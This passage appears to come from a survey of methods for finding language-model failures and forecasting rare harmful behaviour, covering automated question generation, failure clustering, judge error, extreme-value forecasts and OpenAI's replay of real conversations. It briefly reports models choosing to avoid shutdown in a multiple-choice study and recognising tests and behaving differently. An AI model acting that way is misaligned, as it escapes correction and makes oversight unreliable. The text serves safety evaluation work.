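3. Another language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes the follow-up. In the topic tree, it sees typical questions from the topics explored so far and has to choose a different topic. In the variation tree, it changes a detail of the original question.
4. The writer can search the web or run Python code to work out the right answer.
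5. The target model answers, and a judge, also GPT-5.2, compares its answer with the reference answer.
6. The program updates its counts of questions and failures, and starts again from step 2.

To choose a question in step 2, the program calculates

$$\frac{E}{N} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

for each candidate, where *N* is the number of follow-ups it has had, *E* is how many of them the target got wrong, and β sets the weight on exploration. With β = 0.5 and 12 follow-ups under the parent, a question with 6 failures in 10 follow-ups scores 0.85. One with 1 failure in 2 scores 1.06, so the program follows up the less explored question.

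The program then groups the failures into what Huang and colleagues call failure modes. Failures on the same topic can have different causes, so a language model first describes each error, and the program embeds the question and the description together. A clustering program then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures. Active slice discovery instead relies on a person to recognise failures with a shared cause.

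To describe a group of failures, a language model reads about three typical ones and some from the group's edge. Each edge case is paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. For example, if the failures and the paired successes all involve converting times between cities, but only the failures cross midnight, the description should mention midnight.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on the new questions formed 10 groups, compared with 4 on the original benchmarks. But for the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of cases fitted no group.

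The error rates also depend heavily on which model writes the questions:

| Target model | Average error, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing | Average error, Llama 3.3 70B writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini does about as well as GPT-5.2 on Claude's questions but clearly worse on Llama's. Oddly, Llama's questions exposed more failures, although Llama is the older and generally weaker model. Its questions may have been harder, or more of its reference answers may have been wrong.

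The same caution applies to progress over time. In another comparison, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups fell from 16 to 5. The remaining weaknesses included very specialised topics, such as hyperfine splitting, a detail of certain spectroscopy measurements. But GPT-5.2 had 10 groups when either Claude or Llama wrote the questions, so the 5 groups do not cover all its weaknesses.

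### A questioner that learns what works

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a model to ask harder questions about pictures, whereas ProbeLLM's question writer does not change during the search. Their questioner receives a photograph and writes two questions, which a target model answers. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is right. A valid question makes sense on its own, requires looking at the picture and has one clear answer.

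Reinforcement learning then adjusts the questioner to earn more of the reward

$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

*V* is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The questioner therefore receives a reward only for a valid question that the target gets wrong, and a penalty for an invalid one. The two δ terms reward variety. The first is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same picture. The second is 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words.

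If a question has a similarity of 0.6 to an earlier failure and nine stored questions also begin with "How many", the δ terms add up to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If no stored question shared its opening, they would add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from COCO and the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as both questioner and target.

| Questioner | Valid questions the target got wrong | Distinct skills tested |
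|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 126 |
| Reinforcement learning after training on existing test questions | 50.7% | 109 |
| Reinforcement learning without the variety terms | 66.7% | 108 |

The 126 and 109 are counts of the skills that the questions tested, although the paper's conclusion presents them as numbers of failures. A language model assigned the skills, and the counts leave out skills with 20 or fewer questions. Eleven skills, including spotting damage and comparing parts of objects, appeared only in questions from the methods that used reinforcement learning.

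Early in training, the questions were short and direct. Later ones described objects indirectly, by position or texture, so the target had to work out which object the question referred to before answering. The indirect descriptions made the questions harder but also less like what most people would ask.

A stronger questioner found weaknesses that a weaker one missed. When the topic was user interfaces, a newer target with 8 billion parameters failed 23.5% of the questions from the 3-billion-parameter questioner but 50% of those from a 7-billion-parameter one. A low failure rate in such a search can therefore mean the questions were too easy.

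### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

ProbeLLM groups failures by what went wrong in the answers. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, on the theory that tasks with the same pattern of failures need the same skill. If models A and C fail two tasks that B and D pass, the tasks probably belong together, even if one is about chemistry and the other about code.

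Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed. Saban represented each task mainly by which models passed or failed it, and to a small extent by an embedding of its text. The tasks formed 25 groups, and 86.7% of the groups in this analysis drew on more than one benchmark. More than half of the results were missing because public data for 12 of the models covered only three benchmarks. Saban filled these gaps with each model's average.

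The groups can reduce the number of tasks needed to test a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the others, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the groups from the left-out model's weakest to its strongest. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the true one, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Choosing the 50 tasks at random gave 0.34, and spreading them across the benchmarks gave 0.64. The advantage disappeared with 100 tasks, where spreading them across the groups gave 0.74 and across the benchmarks 0.76.

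Saban then applied the method to 363 conversations with up to six levels of depth, grouping them only by which of five models passed or failed each one. The largest group contained 162 conversations that all five models failed. Saban reports that most of these were at the deepest level, although the collection had only 96 such conversations, so they can make up at most 59% of the group. Another group of 42 conversations, which every model passed, were all at depth zero. Depth was not an input to the grouping, so this suggests that models do worse deep in a conversation.

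This does not show why the models fail. Every task that all the models fail has the same pattern, so the method groups these tasks together whatever caused the failures. A long conversation may also contain more instructions, and a model could fail because of the extra instructions rather than the length. A developer could test which is the cause by padding a short conversation with harmless exchanges.

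The smaller groups are weaker evidence. In one group of 11 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% and the other models 85% to 100%. The published confidence intervals overlap, at 40% to 91.5% for Sonnet and 74.1% to 100% for the others, but Saban says they don't and treats the difference as real for that reason.

### False failures and repeated failures

All these methods count an answer as a failure when an automatic check rejects it, and the check can be wrong. If a model's true failure rate is *r*, the measured rate is

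$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

where *s* is the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* is the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. With a true failure rate of 40%, an *s* of 95% and an *f* of 1%, the measured rate is 38.6%, which is close. With a true rate of 0.1%, it is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported failures are false. A judge that is good enough for common failures can therefore be useless for rare ones, unless people recheck every case it flags.

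Wrong reference answers can also make a model appear to fail when it is right. When people checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions, they agreed with every decision by the judge but found that only 93.6% of the reference answers were correct. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore appear to fail about 6% of the questions. This matters little for a model with an error rate of 80%, but it could account for a fifth of the failures of a model with an error rate of 29%. The search may make the problem worse because it favours questions whose follow-ups produce failures, including those on topics where the question writer keeps getting the reference answer wrong.

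The visual questions were harder to judge. Jain and colleagues computed their final scores with Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the main training. It agreed with human raters on 80% of decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of decisions about whether the target had failed. The raters were probably wrong in some of the disagreements, but the disagreement rates are much larger than the gap of about 8 percentage points between reinforcement learning and the best earlier method. The comparison between the two methods is fair only if the judge makes similar mistakes on the questions from each.

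Some of the failures in Saban's results seem more likely to come from a problem with the prompts or scoring of the newer models than from a real weakness. The leading models all failed the same 836 tasks, and 809 of these came from two of the six benchmarks. One was MBPP, a collection of mostly basic Python problems. In a group of business questions, GPT-5.4 failed 96%, while Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed 52%. The older models' results came from a public leaderboard with its own scoring.

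Repeated questions inflate the counts in a different way. The 66.7% failure rate that Jain and colleagues measured without the variety terms came from a questioner that had learned to reuse a few successful templates, such as questions beginning with "How many". Similarly, if ProbeLLM finds that a model can't convert a time from Tokyo to New York and writes 20 versions with other cities, the model may fail all 21 questions because of one weakness. The repeats help to confirm that weakness but don't count as new ones.

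### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Some behaviours are so rare that even a perfect judge would find no examples in testing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use language models so much that behaviour never seen in development is likely to appear after release.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour. A model may refuse two requests for instructions to make a poison, yet have a one in a billion chance of complying with one and a one in 1,000 chance of complying with the other. Researchers can estimate this probability by generating many answers to the same query. They can calculate the probability of one exact answer directly by multiplying the probabilities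 the model gives to each successive piece of its text.

The method then looks at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. It converts each probability *p* into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that in many cases the share *S* of queries above a high score will follow

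$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten scores. To find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *pₙ* by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

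| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If 100,000 queries follow this curve and the model answers each once, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is about 10%. An ordinary test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would find the behaviour in only about one in every 1,000 such tests. If it found nothing, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

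### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, and the untuned versions of both. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate.

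Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 are for the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

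An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake, because it can make a model look safe to release. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method. Even perfect knowledge of *pₙ* would not give the exact maximum. With *n* independent queries, the probability that at least one exceeds *pₙ* is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 63\%$$

In the example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore have a probability above 1 in 60 more often than not.

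A more realistic test counted any answer with useful instructions, identified by a keyword. It used at least 100 generated answers to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest query would have a probability above 50% of producing such an answer.

They also tried the method on harmful choices by the model itself, such as avoiding a shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points overall. When no instructions in the small sample had made the harmful choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points.

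### When future queries are different

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries. If the riskiest kinds of query became ten times as common, 100,000 real queries would carry about the same risk as a million test queries. In the example, the expected highest probability would be about 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 60. Attackers could cause such a change by sharing queries that work or by adapting them to the model.

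The ten riskiest test queries may also be unrelated to the real danger. If the model is unsafe in a language that none of the 1,000 queries used, extrapolating from those ten points won't detect the problem. The importance sampling estimate from a simulation without cyclists had the same weakness.

Later studies have used the idea in other settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) created 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, then used 30% of these 7,725 queries to model the risk on the rest. It concludes that this approach can work for unseen queries. But there were only about 2.3 times as many unseen queries as queries used to build the model. If the split was random across all the versions, nearly every request also had versions in both parts, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

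*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies extreme-value forecasts to agents and also trains the agents so that their worst results are easier to forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual rare events, which could replace some of the repeated sampling the forecasts need. Better estimates for the test queries would reduce the error in the fitted line, but future queries could still differ from the test queries.

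### Replaying real conversations

An AI company can make its test queries more realistic by taking them from its own users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes replaying the earlier part of real ChatGPT conversations and having an unreleased model write the next answer. The researchers then search the new answers for misbehaviour and estimate how common each type will be. They can check each estimate after release by measuring real use in the same way, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains.

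OpenAI's announcement *Deployment Simulation* reports an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Those people may use ChatGPT differently from other users.

For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were much better than those from the simpler methods OpenAI compared them with. The models showed test awareness about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

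One new type of misbehaviour appeared in ChatGPT during the period, with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's researchers found afterwards that an automatic review of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, much of the forecast error came from differences between the replay and the real service, such as a replayed web search that might return different results. The researchers also found signs that using the most recent conversations would reduce the error from changes in what people ask. But even recent conversations can't include uses that people won't try until a more capable model is available.

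Outside researchers usually can't repeat this work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies generally can't share private conversations with them. The best evidence about a model's behaviour is therefore often available only to its developer.

Replaying conversations is also plain sampling, so it has trouble with very rare behaviour. That matters because a service that answered a billion queries a day would produce a once-in-a-million behaviour about 1,000 times a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out this limitation and proposes RARETRAP, a method that searches for prompts that lead to severe behaviour and estimates their total probability. The method needs an explicit formula for each prompt's probability, and its estimate applies to real use only as far as that formula matches what people type.
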